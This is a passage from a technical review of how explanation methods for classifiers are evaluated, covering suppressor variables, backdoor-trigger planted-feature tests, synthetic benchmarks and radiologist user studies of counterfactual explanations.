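Feature 2 alone carries no information about the class, but the score x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so a perfect classifier needs both features. Feature 2 is called a suppressor variable because it helps the classifier remove noise. In an image, the noise η could be glare that falls on both the object and an empty patch of wall beside it.

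Take a picture of class +1 with a glare of 2, so x = (3, 2) and the score is 1. The families give these answers:

| Method | Region 1 (object) | Region 2 (wall) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to the boundary | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score lost when set to black | 3 | −2 |
| Change to the nearest natural picture of class −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Change to the picture of class −1 with the same glare | −2 | 0 |

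Only the last row leaves the wall out. The third row shows that realism alone is not enough, because (2, 3) is a natural picture with more glare. A generator would also need a way to determine that the glare should stay fixed.

Wilming and colleagues work out the general case. The two features have noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. If Σ is the table of their variances and covariances, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(1, 0), which gives

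w = α (1, −c·s₁/s₂),

where α scales the length to 1. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. For c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights are 0.703 and −0.711, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight than the feature that carries the class.

For the boundary family, the smallest change follows these weights, so it alters the suppressor whenever c is not zero. The gradient gives the same answer. In the removal family, LIME recovers the weights approximately and SHAP gives the suppressor w₂x₂. For counterfactuals, Wilming and colleagues analyse Wachter's, which again moves to the nearest boundary point. (Their printed formula gives the part to subtract from the input, with a wrong sign in the second entry, instead of the end point. The conclusion is unaffected.)

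They also examine a simple version of the deletion test, which sets a feature's weight to zero and measures how much the squared error grows. For the suppressor, the increase is α²c²s₁². The test therefore counts the suppressor as important and would give a lower score to a map that left it out.

Some methods do give it zero. One multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data, which here yields (α·s₁²·(1 − c²), 0). The others that succeed also use statistics of the training data, while those that fail mostly use only the model. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that SHAP, LIME, Anchors and several others could not reject suppressors either.

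Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the map, and in this example the right answer is known for each purpose. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so by their definition the wall is unimportant. A pathologist using a map to learn about a disease would be misled if it marked the equivalent of the wall. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor in the real world can have no effect on the condition, so a counterfactual that includes one gives useless advice. But someone auditing the classifier should want the wall marked, because painting it white would change the predictions.

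Wilming and colleagues also studied only a linear problem with a perfect suppressor. Real suppressors probably carry a little information about the class, and it is then unclear how much importance an explanation should give them.

### Planting the evidence

Researchers can plant a feature in a deep network and check whether the map highlights it. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this test after finding that random maps often beat real ones in deletion tests. In one program that a network had flagged as vulnerable, removing the 20 per cent of words that either of two explanation methods ranked highest lowered the score by about 72 per cent, while removing a random 20 per cent lowered it by 88 per cent. Much of this is probably because deletion creates off-distribution inputs. On CIFAR-10, a detector flagged 64 per cent of the deletion images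 as off-distribution, but only 10 per cent of the originals.

Their remedy is to check whether a map follows a known trend. They train a network to give a chosen label to any image with a small white square in the corner, then run three tests:

- **Evolving model with a backdoor.** They save copies of the network while it learns the square. As the chosen label becomes more probable, the map's top 10 per cent of pixels should cover more of the square.
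- **Partial trigger.** They show the trained network between 10 and 100 per cent of the square, and again compare the label's probability with how much of the square the map covers.
- **Evolving model.** Without any square, they check whether the map settles down as the network's error does during ordinary training.

Each test's score is the correlation between the two trends. Averaged over the three tests on CIFAR-10, occlusion and a smoothed form of integrated gradients scored 0.71 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.62. LIME and Kernel SHAP did worst on the larger photographs of Tiny ImageNet. Individual tests can disagree sharply, as in the examples He and colleagues plot, where the gradient map scored 0.98 for the evolving backdoor but −0.88 for the partial trigger. They did not test any counterfactual or adversarial search.

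A correlation measures whether coverage rises at the right time, not how high it gets, so a map that covered only a fifth of the square could still score 1. The third test has a similar weakness, because a wrong map can also stabilize. A white square also favors any method that replaces pixels with black, because white and black are as different as possible.

*Feature salience* (2026) raises this last problem for planted features in general. Those that stand out, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, can make methods look better than they are, because a map may mark anything conspicuous. The paper calls for planted features that blend into the background.

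*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) partly does this by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some of the shapes are very small, and the backgrounds are unrelated to the class, so marking them is an error. The test still assumes that the network uses the whole shape, but a corner might be enough to identify a square.

Other benchmarks fix the model as well as the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses small networks with hand-set weights, so each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly. But the contributions are relative to a baseline, so they still depend on the choice of replacement value. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), which covers images, time series and tables, defines the true importance by intervening on the features, so its answer also depends on the kind of intervention.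 *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on artificial tabular data and found that none was best in every setting. It recommends that automated systems let users choose the method and see how accurate it has been.

### Whether people find more faults

A map could also be judged by whether it helps someone catch a classifier's mistakes. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) compared region maps with counterfactuals on this task. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, rated their confidence in 240 predictions of disease from 1 to 5. Half of the predictions were false positives. The radiologists rated each prediction twice, once with three gradient-based maps and once with a counterfactual. The counterfactual was a short looping video of the disease fading from the X-ray, with a heat map of the changes.

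For correct predictions, confidence was 0.15 points higher with the counterfactual (p = 0.01). For false positives, where it should have been lower, it was 0.04 points higher, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.57). The counterfactuals therefore made the radiologists trust correct predictions slightly more without helping them spot wrong ones. The results looked better for lung masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. In some of these X-rays the video shrank an implanted port, which made it obvious that the classifier had mistaken the port for a mass. One radiologist also began to suspect that the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs from the chest tube used to treat them.

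The study had only two readers and found such small differences that it doesn't show which kind of explanation is better. It also compared a region map alone with a region map plus a video, because the counterfactual came with its own map.

Studies of either kind alone have had mixed results. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people recruited online saw a few examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its output on seven new images. Those shown a wrong map, which marked whatever was visually conspicuous regardless of the classifier, predicted worse than those shown no map. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that region maps helped people with machine-learning experience choose the better model or predict its behaviour, though its sample was too small to detect slight improvements.

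In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021), people tried to predict when a model would answer correctly. Seeing its answers to edited images helped them more than seeing random examples. The benefit disappeared when the model's attention values, rather than a person, determined which objects to remove.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would train several models, some of which rely on a planted spurious correlation, give data scientists either Grad-CAM maps or counterfactuals, and measure how often they correctly identify the faulty models. These answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike ratings of confidence, and no one has to decide in advance what should replace a pixel, as they would for a deletion test.
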